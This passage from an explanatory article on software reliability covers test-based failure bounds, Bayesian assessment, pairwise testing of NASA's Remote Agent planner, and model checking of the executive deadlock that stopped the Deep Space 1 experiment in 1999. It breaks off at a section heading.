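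The requirements for the better testbeds were even weaker. The month on single-board computers amounts to about four one-week cases, which gives an upper bound of 53% on the probability of failure per week. The single week on the flight testbeds gives a bound of 95%, which rules out almost nothing. These tests were still useful because they could find timing and hardware problems, not because of the number of runs. To get a bound of 1%, the team would have needed 299 failure-free weeks, or nearly six simulated years, on one version of the software.

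Whether the satellite's failure rate in flight exceeded the 5.6% bound depends on what counts as a failure. NASA JPL counted about 25 anomalies in 22 months, or roughly one every four weeks, which is far above the bound. Counting only the four that caused images to be lost gives about 4% per week, which is below it. The comparison is rough, because the agent did not run continuously in the early months and many anomalies involved hardware or people that the simulation left out. For the same reasons, the 5.6% bound applies to the simulated satellite and should not be read as a prediction for the real one.

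### A helicopter for Mars

A more recent set of simulations has the same form. Di Pierno, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Autonomy Framework for a Future Mars Science Helicopter*, tested software for a possible successor to Ingenuity, the helicopter that made 72 flights on Mars. The software's top layer is a finite state machine whose states are phases of the flight, such as takeoff, mission or landing. Within each state, a *behaviour tree* (a branching structure of actions, checks and fallbacks) carries out the tasks. Certain events move the machine to another state. For example, a low battery triggers a landing, and a critically low battery triggers an emergency landing.

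The team ran 170 simulated missions and in each one triggered one of six events, chosen at random, during one of four states. The software made the correct transition every time. At 95% confidence, 170 passes put an upper bound of about 1.75% on the failure rate.

That figure is for the whole mixture of events. Critically low battery accounted for 25 of the runs, so the bound for that event alone is about 11%. Each combination of event and state occurred between 5 and 10 times, so the bound for a single combination is between 26% and 45%.

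Those last numbers are probably too pessimistic. If the software's response depends only on the event and the current state, there are 24 combinations, and the team tested all of them. But that conclusion relies on the software's design, not the number of runs, and would need separate evidence that nothing else affects the response.

The 1.75% applies to flights in which an event occurs, not to all flights, because the team triggered an event in every run. Most real flights would presumably have none. If one flight in ten had such an event, a 1.75% chance of a wrong response would affect 0.175% of flights. The true frequency of such events is unknown because nobody has built the helicopter.

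The 170 runs also assumed that the problem had already been detected. A separate health monitor handles detection, and the team tested it in another 100 runs with simulated faults. Its detection accuracy was over 98.5%, but not perfect. A fault it misses never reaches the state machine, so missed faults could cause as much trouble as wrong transitions. None of the 100 missions ended in a crash, which gives an upper bound of about 3% on the chance of a crash per mission under those test conditions.

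Di Pierno and colleagues also sent each event five times to a real drone on a tether, and all 30 flights went correctly. They report a further 400 development flights and competition runs, some in a search-and-rescue project, with no software failure. If these were a random sample, they would put an upper bound of about 0.75% on the failure rate. However, they were flights on Earth, and software usually changes during development, so the later versions probably had fewer than 400 flights.

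### Failures too rare to test for

For systems that operate continuously, counting hours is more natural than counting runs. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of t hours without one is e^(−λt). This chance falls to 5% when t ≈ 3 ÷ λ.

The usual requirement for the most critical systems on airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Demonstrating this by testing takes about 3 × 10⁹ hours without failure, or about 342,000 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that the requirement isn't absurdly strict, because a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour still means about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over a 30-year lifetime, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

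In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center reached the same conclusion with an even stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

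Engineers sometimes predict a program's failure rate by plotting how it falls as they remove bugs and extending the curve. Butler and Finelli tried this as a way around the problem, using a program from an earlier experiment whose failure probability per input had dropped from 98% to 0.08% over six bug fixes. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take 340,000 years of testing.

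Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that the majority agree on. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in 10¹² executions. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Without independence, testers have to measure the rate of coincident failures directly, which would again take hundreds of thousands of years.

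Butler and Finelli did find one exception, for systems that rarely have to act but that testers can run quickly. The expected test time is

(time per test × inputs per mission) ÷ acceptable failure probability.

A flight-control computer handles ten inputs per second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. For a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second per test, the expected testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. Onboard planners also make decisions fairly rarely, but testing one of those decisions can take hours.

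A spacecraft usually doesn't need a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour, because there is only one of it. Suppose a mission lasts ten years and its operators accept a 1% chance of a fatal software failure. If they treat each mission as a single draw, they need 299 simulated missions without failure, or 2,990 years of simulated flight. On 100 computers that each run 100 times faster than real time, this would take about 109 days.

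Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and recognised that faster computers had changed the problem. When simulating enough hours takes little computing time, the main doubt shifts from the size of the sample to whether the simulator and the test oracle are trustworthy. They also objected to being credited with a fixed limit, often 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, because they held that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

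The requirements had become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, but the figure for a reactor design proposed in 2011 was 10⁻⁹.

### Bringing in earlier evidence

The calculations so far ignore anything known about the software before the tests. In practice, engineers have reviewed the code, perhaps proved parts of it correct, and seen similar systems work. A *Bayesian* analysis expresses this knowledge as a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, called the *prior*, and updates it with the test results.

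Littlewood and Strigini first tried a prior that treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is then

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

Under the Bayesian method, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. To have an even chance of surviving 10⁹ hours, it must already have run for 10⁹ hours, so the method does not reduce the testing needed.

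A more confident prior reduces the testing needed, but Littlewood and Strigini showed how confident that prior may have to be. They asked what an engineer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after only 1,000 hours without failure, that the system had a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In two examples that satisfy the equations, the engineer already puts the chance at 45.8% and 49.9% before the test begins, so the test adds almost nothing.

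It is also hard to justify any particular prior in full. An engineer may have grounds for saying "I am 90% sure that the failure probability is below 0.1%", but not for specifying how that 90% is spread between zero and 0.1%. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires only a partial statement like this one. It uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable answer.

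Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review the basic case. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most b, a less demanding limit. The worst prior puts all of the favourable probability at exactly ε, and all of the rest just above b, where a system that breaks the limit is hardest to detect. After n passes, the confidence that the system meets the limit is then at least

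θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

With ε at 0.1%, b at 1% and a target of 95% confidence, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Prior confidence that p is at most 0.1% | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 75% | 204 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

If the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the system meets the limit, the method saves almost three quarters of the 299 runs. At 95%, it requires no tests, which clearly illustrates the objection about priors. At 50%, it requires more runs than the ordinary bound because it assumes that half of the probability lies just on the wrong side of the limit.

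One possible source for a prior of 90% is the record of the development process. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and nothing else is known, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give about 92%. But this assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and that somebody has established that all ten products really were reliable enough, which for very low failure rates is the original problem again. Confident analyses in general are also open to doubt. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that intensive and expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities "are so often wrong".

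The most conservative prior for one claim may not be the most conservative for another. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst prior for the claim that the next m runs will all succeed. Suppose an assessor has the same 90% confidence in a failure rate of 0.1% or lower, 300 runs have passed, and the next 300 matter. By the paper's formula, the worst place for the remaining 10% is at about 0.34%, rather than just above 1%, because a system with that failure rate could plausibly pass the first 300 runs and would still be likely to fail in the next 300. The chance of 300 more successes is then at least 72%, a more cautious answer than the prior from the first claim would give.

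### When the runs are not independent

All of these formulas, Bayesian or not, multiply probabilities as though each run were independent of the others. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can make the resulting claims dangerously optimistic. Salako and Zhao explain that failures cluster because one failure may corrupt the software's internal state and cause the next, or because a vehicle may enter difficult conditions and stay in them for a while.

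They also found that if the assessor isn't confident enough at the start, a long series of successes can eventually *reduce* confidence in the system, and a few failures might have been more reassuring than none.

An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the runs are independent and that each has a 0.1% chance of failing. The assessor gives the other 10% to the possibility that the runs are perfectly correlated, with a chance of just over 1% that they all fail and otherwise all pass. After 1,000 passes, confidence in the first possibility falls from 90% to 77%, and after 3,000 it falls to 31%. Independent runs should have produced about three failures by then, so the unbroken passes are better evidence that the tests cannot fail than that the system rarely does.

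That isn't far-fetched for spacecraft. On Earth Observing-1, the simulated transceiver always gave the expected readings, so the downlink check could never fail.

Littlewood and Strigini came to favour a different kind of prior evidence. In their 2011 article, they argue that reviews and proofs, which aim to remove every fault, support a *probability of perfection* (the chance that the software has no faults) and are not direct evidence for any particular failure rate. This probability is especially useful for long missions. Software with a 1% chance of failing each week has only a 59% chance of running for a year without failing, whereas software with a 90% chance of being perfect has at least a 90% chance of running for any number of years without failing. To estimate the probability of perfection, engineers would need to know how often "proved" properties turn out to be false, and as of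 2011 nobody was collecting those figures.

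## Pairwise testing of the Remote Agent planner

Randomly drawn tests include an unusual combination of parameter values only by chance. In the Earth Observing-1 tests, two particular parameters both took extreme values in about one nominal test in 480. The engineers who tested the Remote Agent planner on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe instead picked a few values for each parameter and built a test set in which every possible pair of values appeared at least once.

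The planner was part of the Remote Agent, an experimental program that controlled the probe for a few days in May 1999. In *Planning at 96 Million Kilometers from Earth*, Muscettola (2000) calls it the first automatic planner to operate in interplanetary space.

### Two ways for a planner to fail

When the Remote Agent needed a plan, its executive (the component that carries plans out) put the spacecraft into an idle state and sent the planner a start time and a description of the spacecraft's condition. The mission manager supplied the goals, such as photographs of asteroids for navigation or long periods of ion-engine thrust. The planner then typically had one to four hours to find a schedule that satisfied every constraint in its model of the spacecraft. Whenever it found a conflict, it went back to an earlier choice.

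The Remote Agent planner had to produce a plan within the time limit, and the plan had to be correct. Because the number of possible schedules grows exponentially, there will always be some inputs for which a plan exists but the planner can't find it in time. Smith and colleagues therefore aimed to show that the planner would finish in time for all of the most likely inputs and a high proportion of the others, but they made no such allowance for incorrect plans.

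Smith, Millar and colleagues (1999) would have preferred to prove that the planner's model implied the requirements, but thought this was almost certainly undecidable in general. In *Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy*, they also ruled out exercising every path through the code, as testers of conventional flight software often try to do, because autonomous software has to respond to too many situations.

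Smith and colleagues therefore had to rely on a sample, reasoning that if a representative set of cases passed, the planner would probably be correct for all inputs. They wanted the sample to represent the possible output plans, but testers can choose only the inputs. Testers of expert systems sometimes work backwards from the conclusions they want to see to the inputs that produce them. The team could not see how to do this for a planner's search with a reasonable number of cases, so they varied the inputs and relied on this to vary the plans.

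### Twenty parameters

The team described the planner's input with 20 parameters. They included the state of the camera, the direction the spacecraft was facing, the thrust level of the ion engine, the length of each turn, and the seed for the random numbers that the planner used to choose between equally good options. Three of the parameters had two test values each, twelve had three, one had four, one had five, two had six, and the plan's start time had ten. The number of combinations is

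2³ × 3¹² × 4 × 5 × 6² × 10 = 30,611,001,600,

or about 31 billion, before anyone removes the impossible ones. At the team's pace of about ten cases per working day, running them all would have taken about 12 million years.

### Covering every pair

Three of the two-valued parameters are enough to show how all-pairs selection works. The camera's switch is off or ready, the camera is healthy or faulty, and the navigator wants to photograph either 2 or 20 targets in each session. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

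| Test | Switch | Camera | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Healthy | 2 |
| 2 | Off | Faulty | 20 |
| 3 | Ready | Healthy | 20 |
| 4 | Ready | Faulty | 2 |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs of values. A table like this is called a *covering array*. Each test covers several pairs. For example, test 1 covers "off and healthy", "off and 2 targets", and "healthy and 2 targets".

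An *interaction fault* is a defect that appears only when two or more parameters take particular values together. This array will trigger every fault that depends on one or two of the three parameters. It will miss a fault that requires a ready switch, a faulty camera and 20 targets, because no test contains all three.

The savings increase quickly as parameters are added. If the spacecraft has a second camera with its own switch, health and targets, the array's three columns can be copied so that the second camera always matches the first. The four tests then cover all pairs among the six parameters except those in which a parameter differs from its own copy, such as one switch off and the other ready. Two more tests cover these pairs. One gives the first camera all the values from test 1 and the second camera all the opposite values, and the other swaps the two cameras' values. Repeating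 this step doubles the number of parameters and adds only two tests, so six tests cover every pair for six parameters, eight for twelve, and ten for twenty-four.

Each doubling of the number of parameters adds two tests, which means that the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters. With *v* values per parameter, each doubling adds *v*(*v* − 1) tests, so the total grows roughly as *v*² log *k* for *k* parameters. (Smith and colleagues give the factor as *v*/2 instead of *v*². That can't be right in general, because two ten-valued parameters have 100 pairs of values between them and each test contains only one.)

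More sophisticated constructions need fewer tests than copying columns does. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) gives an array of six tests, the fewest possible, that covers every pair of values for ten two-valued parameters. *Combinatorial Testing* (Bryce, Lei and colleagues, 2010) reports that as few as 45 tests can cover every pair for 20 parameters with five values each, which have about 95 trillion combinations.

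The method extends to triples and larger groups. In *t*-way coverage, every combination of values for every *t* parameters appears in at least one test. NIST gives an example with 34 on-off parameters, which have 17 billion possible combinations, where 33 tests cover all triples. The number of tests rises steeply with *t*, growing as *v*ᵗ log *k* for *k* parameters with *v* values each. For the Remote Agent planner, the start time had ten values, and the engine's goals and the length of turns had six each. If the operating constraints are ignored, covering every combination of those three parameters alone would take 360 tests, or 36 working days at the team's pace. The whole set had to be run again for each new version of the software, which arrived every six to eight weeks.

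### A second set that changed one value at a time

Failures in all-pairs tests are hard to diagnose because each case differs from the expected mission in many ways at once. When the planner failed to find a plan, it was often unclear which difference had caused the failure.

The team therefore built a second set of tests. They started from a baseline case known to produce a valid plan and changed one parameter value at a time, so that any failure could be traced to the changed value. When an all-pairs case failed and shared a value with a failed one-change case, the team first assumed that both failures had the same cause. They investigated further only if the all-pairs case still failed after that cause was fixed.

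This "all-values" set grows in proportion to the number of values. For *n* parameters, it needs one baseline case plus *v* − 1 cases for each parameter with *v* values, which comes to 54 for the 20 parameters. The actual set was larger because the spacecraft's operating rules forbade some combinations, and the test generator dealt with this by building separate sets for three situations:

| Situation | All-pairs cases | All-values cases |
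|---|---|---|
| 12-hour mission profile | 24 | 23 |
| Six-day profile, new plan after a failed one | 61 | 51 |
| Six-day profile, plan starting on schedule | 41 | 45 |
| Total | 126 | 119 |

Another 22 cases tested the planner's interfaces with other software. That makes 267, although Smith and colleagues give the total as 289 elsewhere in the paper. The difference is 22, so they may have counted the interface cases twice.

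### What the tests found

Smith and colleagues sorted the bugs by type and by how the team found them:

| Type of bug | Found by all-values tests | Found only by all-pairs tests | Found in other ways | Share found by the two test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 | 97% |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 | 82% |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 | 54% |
| Planning engine | 22 | 5 | 30 | 47% |
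| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 | 67% |

The two test sets together found 74 (88%) of the 84 bugs that violated one of the planner's two main requirements, but only about half of the interface and engine bugs. Other bugs were found through the 22 interface cases or by chance during development.

These percentages are shares of the bugs that somebody found. The total leaves out any bug that nobody found, so the true detection rate could be lower.

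Changing one value at a time found 104 bugs, and the all-pairs set found 25 more, an increase of 24% (Smith and colleagues say 20%). Pairs mattered most for the time limit, where they accounted for 12 of the 32 bugs that the two sets found, compared with 5 of 42 for incorrect plans. This is probably because a planner runs out of time when several constraints conflict, and changing a single value is less likely to cause such a conflict.

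The all-pairs tests missed a bug that the team found by luck during integration. Smith and colleagues count it as a three-parameter interaction, which all-pairs testing isn't designed to find. Covering all triples might have missed it too, because a covering array only combines the values a tester puts into it, and one of the three quantities, the ion engine's start-up time, is not in the list of 20 parameters.

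### Start times and the late change of plan

The team chose start times more carefully just before the flight. They used their knowledge of the planner's model to identify 25 *boundary times* at which the plan's structure would change, for instance because an activity no longer fitted before a navigation window. They ran 88 cases that started at, near or between those times. The team found two new bugs and calculated from the results that 0.5% of start times would leave the planner without a plan.

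That is a much stronger result than 88 random tests could give. Even if all 88 had passed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would have been about 3.3%, and a bound of 0.5% would have required 598 passes. The result is stronger because it assumes that plans with the same structure succeed or fail together. The 0.5% applies only to start times, with the goals fixed at those of the final mission profile.

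The team had concentrated its tests on variations of the two profiles it expected to fly, one lasting 12 hours and the other six days. At the last minute, for operational reasons outside the team's control, the six-day profile was cut to a final length of two days. Five goals were dropped, and the others kept their order but moved closer together.

Smith and colleagues contradict themselves about whether the new profiles exposed new bugs. They write that the profiles fortunately exposed none, since there would have been little time to fix any. But they also write that the shorter schedule removed the slack between activities, which made the planner backtrack more and "caused new convergence failures", meaning that it failed to find plans in time. Perhaps they regarded these failures as a limit of the search and not as bugs, but their table of bugs has a row for this type of failure.

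Either way, the change showed a weakness in the choice of parameters. A lack of slack is a property of the whole schedule, and no single pair of values produces it. To cover more possible profiles, Smith and colleagues proposed giving every goal its own parameters, with up to three goals of each type. This would take 140 parameters. With three values each, they would need 175 all-pairs cases, not many more than the 126 already run, while the all-values set would grow from 119 to 884. Many of the generated profiles would be impossible, though, and deciding whether an arbitrary set of goals can be achieved is at least as hard as planning.

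In flight, the planner showed no faults. (A deadlock did occur in the Remote Agent's executive, which, as McHale reported, about 3,000 runs on Earth had never revealed.)

### How many parameters does a fault need?

Pairs brought only a modest gain, so Smith and colleagues guessed that triples would find even fewer new bugs and that the point of diminishing returns would come at some small number of parameters, but they had no data beyond pairs.

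Kuhn and Reilly (2002) examined this guess in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*. They read 194 bug reports for the Mozilla web browser and 171 for the Apache web server, and counted how many conditions had to hold for each bug to appear. For example, one bug left a window blank until the user typed a search term. They counted this as one condition because opening the window was enough to trigger the bug.

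Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, added 329 error reports from a large scientific database under development at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Other studies covered recalled medical devices and flaws in network security products. NIST's summary gives the cumulative percentage of failures that each number of parameters can trigger:

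| Parameters involved | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA database | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| Up to 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| Up to 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| Up to 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| Up to 5 | | 99% | 96% | | 100% |
| Up to 6 | | 100% | 100% | | |

None of these failures needed a combination of more than six parameters. Testing larger combinations brings diminishing returns, as Smith and colleagues guessed, but testing only pairs would have missed 3% to 38% of the failures. NIST considers pairwise testing insufficient for mission-critical software.

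One possible explanation is that a fault is often in a branch that the program enters only when certain conditions hold, and most such conditions involve few variables. NIST analysed 7,685 branching expressions from the software of five airborne systems. About 74% involved a single variable and 99% involved four or fewer, although one involved 19.

The table does not establish a general law. For the medical devices, only 109 of 342 recall reports contained enough detail to count the conditions. Kuhn and Reilly point out that bug databases contain the bugs that people found, which may be the easier ones. The server reports, on the other hand, may overstate the number of conditions, because they often listed a full set of configuration settings, of which perhaps only one or two mattered. NIST also suggests that as testers remove the simple faults, the remaining ones may involve more parameters,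 so a mature program could have a higher proportion of complex faults than a new one.

Kuhn and colleagues' figures also assume that a tester would have included the right values, which a tester cannot be sure of doing, because they come from counting the conditions behind known failures. The two Remote Agent test sets used a few hand-picked values per parameter and found lower percentages of all known bugs, 54% with single values and 67% with pairs. Many of the remaining bugs may have involved only one or two parameters whose critical values were not tested.

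The rule also fits a planner poorly, because many small demands can together make it exceed its time limit even when any two or three of them would be harmless. Kuhn and colleagues warn that combinatorial testing may work less well for real-time software, or for any software whose behaviour depends on the order of events. An array of starting conditions does not test what happens when a fault interrupts the fourth activity instead of the second.

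### Learned systems

NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, a page updated in June 2026, applies the six-parameter rule to self-driving cars. It recommends testing all combinations of five to seven factors for high assurance. Its example is a fatal crash that involved four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle relative to the car. It also quotes a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues, in which tests covering all triples found every type of fault in a set of driving experiments, but random and search-based tests did not always do so.

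But the same page describes testing systems that include neural networks as an unsolved problem. The fault records behind the rule come from conventional programs, and the explanation based on simple branches does not carry over to a neural network, where a decision can depend slightly on every part of the input at once.

Wan and Wang (2026) provide more direct evidence in *M3-Test*. They tested four fairly small models that answer questions about images. They altered the image in one of five ways, such as blurring it, and the question in one of five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each alteration had four strengths, giving 5 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 400 combinations. They ran all 400 on each of 1,500 questions, so they could check exactly what a smaller test set would have missed.

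Of the questions that a model answered correctly both in their original form and with each alteration alone, between 21% and 61%, depending on the model, failed under at least one combination of alterations. A covering array of 25 tests, which includes every pair of values for the four parameters, exposed only 51% to 57% of these vulnerable questions.

This is a clear exception to the idea that testing pairs is nearly enough. The array contained every pair of values, so it would have exposed any failure that a single pair could cause. For almost half of the vulnerable questions, therefore, every failure depended on at least three of the four parameters. The array beat 25 random tests, which found 40% to 46% of the vulnerable questions. But starting with the strongest alterations found 61% to 68%, and ordering tests by what had made other models fail found 66% to 80%.

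Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TestifAI*, report a more encouraging result for averages. They tested five image and language models with up to three alterations at a time, each at one of five strengths or absent, which gives 216 combinations. They measured accuracy on the 91 combinations with at most two alterations and used the results to train a statistical model to predict accuracy on the 125 with three. Its predictions for groups of combinations were generally within seven percentage points of the actual accuracy. Where all three alterations were strong, the largest error was about 11 points.

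The two results are compatible. Accuracy averaged over thousands of inputs tends to fall smoothly as conditions worsen, so it can be predicted from simpler tests. Failures of particular inputs under particular combinations of conditions are much less regular. An average with an error of several points offers little reassurance for a spacecraft that will meet each situation once.

### Why covering every pair gives no failure probability

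Smith and colleagues acknowledged that after all their tests they had "no objective measure of the delivered reliability". Running more all-pairs tests would not have given them such a measure.

Full pairwise coverage is compatible with any failure probability between 0% and 100%, because it does not measure how often each combination will arise. Suppose, in the small camera array, that the planner works in the four combinations the array includes and fails in the four it leaves out. The tests cover every pair, and all of them pass. The planner would still fail every time on a mission that used only the untested combinations, and would never fail on one that used only the tested ones.

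A covering array generator picks each of the 126 all-pairs cases to fill the gaps left by the others, so the cases can't be treated as random draws. It also includes rare values about as often as the number of tests allows, whatever their frequency in flight. If 126 tests drawn at random from this artificial mixture all passed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 2.4%, but it would apply to the mixture and not to the mission.

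All-pairs testing can support a claim about the probability that the planner has no faults, rather than about its failure rate. If no fault needs more than two parameters, the chosen values represent all the others, and the oracle recognises every bad plan, then a planner that passes is correct for every input. An engineer who is still 90% sure of all three conditions after the tests can be at least 90% sure that the planner has no faults. That confidence in the conditions has to be based on other evidence, such as the fault records of similar software. This planner's own record already included a fault that needed three parameters, which is evidence against the first condition.

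Testers can combine the two methods by drawing one set of scenarios from the operational distribution to bound the failure probability, and using a covering array to test the rare pairs that the random set would probably miss. NIST provides a tool that measures what share of all pairs or triples an existing test set covers.

Smith and colleagues most wanted a coverage measure designed for planners. Coverage of input pairs doesn't measure how much of the planner's model the tests have exercised, and as far as they knew, nobody had developed a measure that did. Without one, they relied on intuition and probably ran more cases than they needed. They had high confidence in the planner near the expected mission and very low confidence elsewhere.

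They suggested a few coverage measures. One would count how many of the model's constraints the test plans had used, and in which forms. Another would be based on goals that compete for the same resource. If two types of goal both use power, for example, the tests should include overloads caused by several goals of one type, several of the other, and a mixture. To evaluate a measure, testers could plant known faults in a planner and see whether test sets with higher coverage caught more of them.

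Researchers on automated driving have since moved in this direction. *WM-Cov* (2026) scores a set of simulated drives by what happened in them as well as by their starting conditions. The categories include how the vehicles interacted, what the car did and how it failed, and the score combines coverage of single categories with coverage of pairs. The testers choose the weights, so the score is useful for comparing two test sets or finding gaps, but a score of 90% does not mean the car is safe in 90% of situations.

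## Model checking and the Remote Agent deadlock

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 after thousands of runs on Earth. Within a day, its executive stopped because two of its threads (parts of a program that run side by side) were each waiting for the other. Two years earlier, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center had found the same kind of mistake in another part of the executive without running the program. They used *model checking*, in which a computer searches every state that a simplified model of the software can reach.

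Sampling is a poor way to find a defect like this, however well the testers choose their scenarios. They can set the spacecraft's starting state, goals and faults, but usually not the order in which the processor switches between threads. A covering array doesn't help, because that order isn't one of its parameters. A model checker controls the order and tries every possibility, including those that would occur only once in a million runs. If the search finishes without finding a violation, the model contains none, and this conclusion doesn't require an operational distribution or a confidence level.

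### How the search works

A model consists of *states*, including at least one starting state, and *transitions*, which are the allowed moves from one state to the next. The user adds a *property* to check, for instance that the program never gets stuck before it finishes. In its simplest form, the search works as follows.

1. Put the starting states on a list.
2. Take a state off the list and check whether it violates the property.
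3. Work out every state that one transition can lead to, and add any new ones to the list.
4. Repeat until a state violates the property or the list is empty.

If the checker finds a violation, it prints the sequence of steps that led there, called a *counterexample*. If the list runs out without a violation, the property holds in every reachable state. Pecheur points out that the checker can also go back to an intermediate state and try another branch, whereas a tester has to restart the whole system for each run.

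In an invented example with two processes, a planner sends the executive a message and waits for a reply. The executive checks for a message and replies if there is one. If there is none, it sleeps until a signal from the planner wakes it. The planner signals once, when it sends the message, and the signal has no effect if the executive is still awake.

| State | Executive | Planner | Possible next states |
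|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About to check | About to send | 2, 3 |
| 2 | About to sleep | About to send | 4, 5 |
| 3 | About to check | Waiting for reply | 6 |
| 4 | Asleep | About to send | 6 |
| 5 | About to sleep | Waiting for reply | 7 |
| 6 | About to reply | Waiting for reply | 8 |
| 7 | Asleep | Waiting for reply | None |
| 8 | Finished | Finished | None |

The executive has five possible positions and the planner has three, but only these eight of the 15 combinations are reachable. State 8 is the intended ending. State 7 is a *deadlock*, and the counterexample is the path 1, 2, 5, 7. On this path, the executive checks and finds nothing, the planner sends its message and signal, and then the executive goes to sleep. The signal came too early to wake it, and the planner won't send another until it gets a reply.

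Suppose the gap between checking and sleeping lasts 10 microseconds, and the message arrives at a random moment within the same second. The deadlock then occurs on average once in 100,000 runs, so 3,000 test runs have a 3% chance of producing it. The model checker can find it by examining at most eight states.

The repair makes the check and the sleep a single step that nothing can interrupt, called a *critical section*. This removes states 2, 5 and 7, and a new search of the remaining five states finds no deadlock.

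### Five errors before the flight

The Ames researchers used a model checker called SPIN to study the Remote Agent's executive in April and May 1997, as Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. The researchers concentrated on the services that stop tasks from interfering with each other. For example, a task that needs the camera on first locks that condition in a table so no other task can switch it off. A monitoring process, the daemon, compares the table with the spacecraft's actual condition and interrupts any task whose locked condition no longer holds. The daemon sleeps when nothing is changing.

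The researchers spent 12 person-weeks translating about 3,000 lines of Lisp by hand into 500 lines of SPIN's own language, and they limited the model to a few tasks and conditions. They checked whether every task releases its locks before it ends, and whether every task that depends on a locked condition stops when that condition fails. Depending on the version of the model, SPIN explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states in 20 seconds or less.

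They found five errors. Four arose because processes could interleave in unexpected ways, and the fifth only made some code run twice. In one of the four, the daemon could interrupt a task that was releasing a lock, leaving the lock in place after the task ended. The programmers had protected all the surrounding code against such an interruption, but not the release itself.

Another error was the one in the two-process example. The daemon checked for new events and found none, an event arrived, and the daemon went to sleep without checking again. Havelund and colleagues recommended a critical section to prevent this. The executive's programmers thought they probably would not have found these errors any other way.

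### The deadlock in flight

At 11:04 Pacific time on Monday 17 May 1999, telemetry showed that the Remote Agent was in control of the spacecraft. In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report that the experiment ran smoothly until about seven the next morning, when it became clear that the software had not switched off the ion engine as planned. The spacecraft was in no danger. Engineers collected information using the executive's low-level commands, which still worked. They then stopped the experiment with about 70% of its objectives achieved.

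By late afternoon they had found the cause, a missing critical section in the code that carries out plans. This allowed a race between two threads, and if they ran in the wrong order, each would wait for an event that only the other could produce.

The team wrote a patch, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because they thought it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was unlikely to happen again. Any change to the program would also have weakened the evidence from all the earlier tests. The team instead designed a six-hour scenario, with a backup procedure in case the deadlock returned, and on Friday the unpatched software achieved the remaining objectives.

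#### Why testing had missed it

This deadlock did not occur in more than 300 hours of system-level testing of the Remote Agent on JPL's flight testbed. Havelund and colleagues explain that the order in which threads run depends heavily on the operating system and on whatever else the computer is doing. Repeated runs on the same testbed probably had similar timing, so thousands of runs may have provided only as much evidence as far fewer independent runs.

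The team had also designed its tests to vary such things as the goals, the faults and when the faults occurred. Most of these variations ran on low-fidelity computers, the fastest of which ran at seven times real time and skipped long idle periods. These computers were well suited to finding errors in the software's logic but reproduced the timing of a flight poorly. Nayak and colleagues report that testing found over 800 bugs in six months. One of the high-fidelity testbeds completed only 10 tests in four weeks.

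Even on a testbed with exactly the same timing as the spacecraft, 300 hours without a deadlock would have been weak evidence that deadlocks were rare. If deadlocks occur at a constant rate, the 95% upper bound on that rate after 300 hours without one is about 1% per hour. At 1% per hour, the chance of a deadlock during a two-day experiment is 38%.

### Finding the same error again

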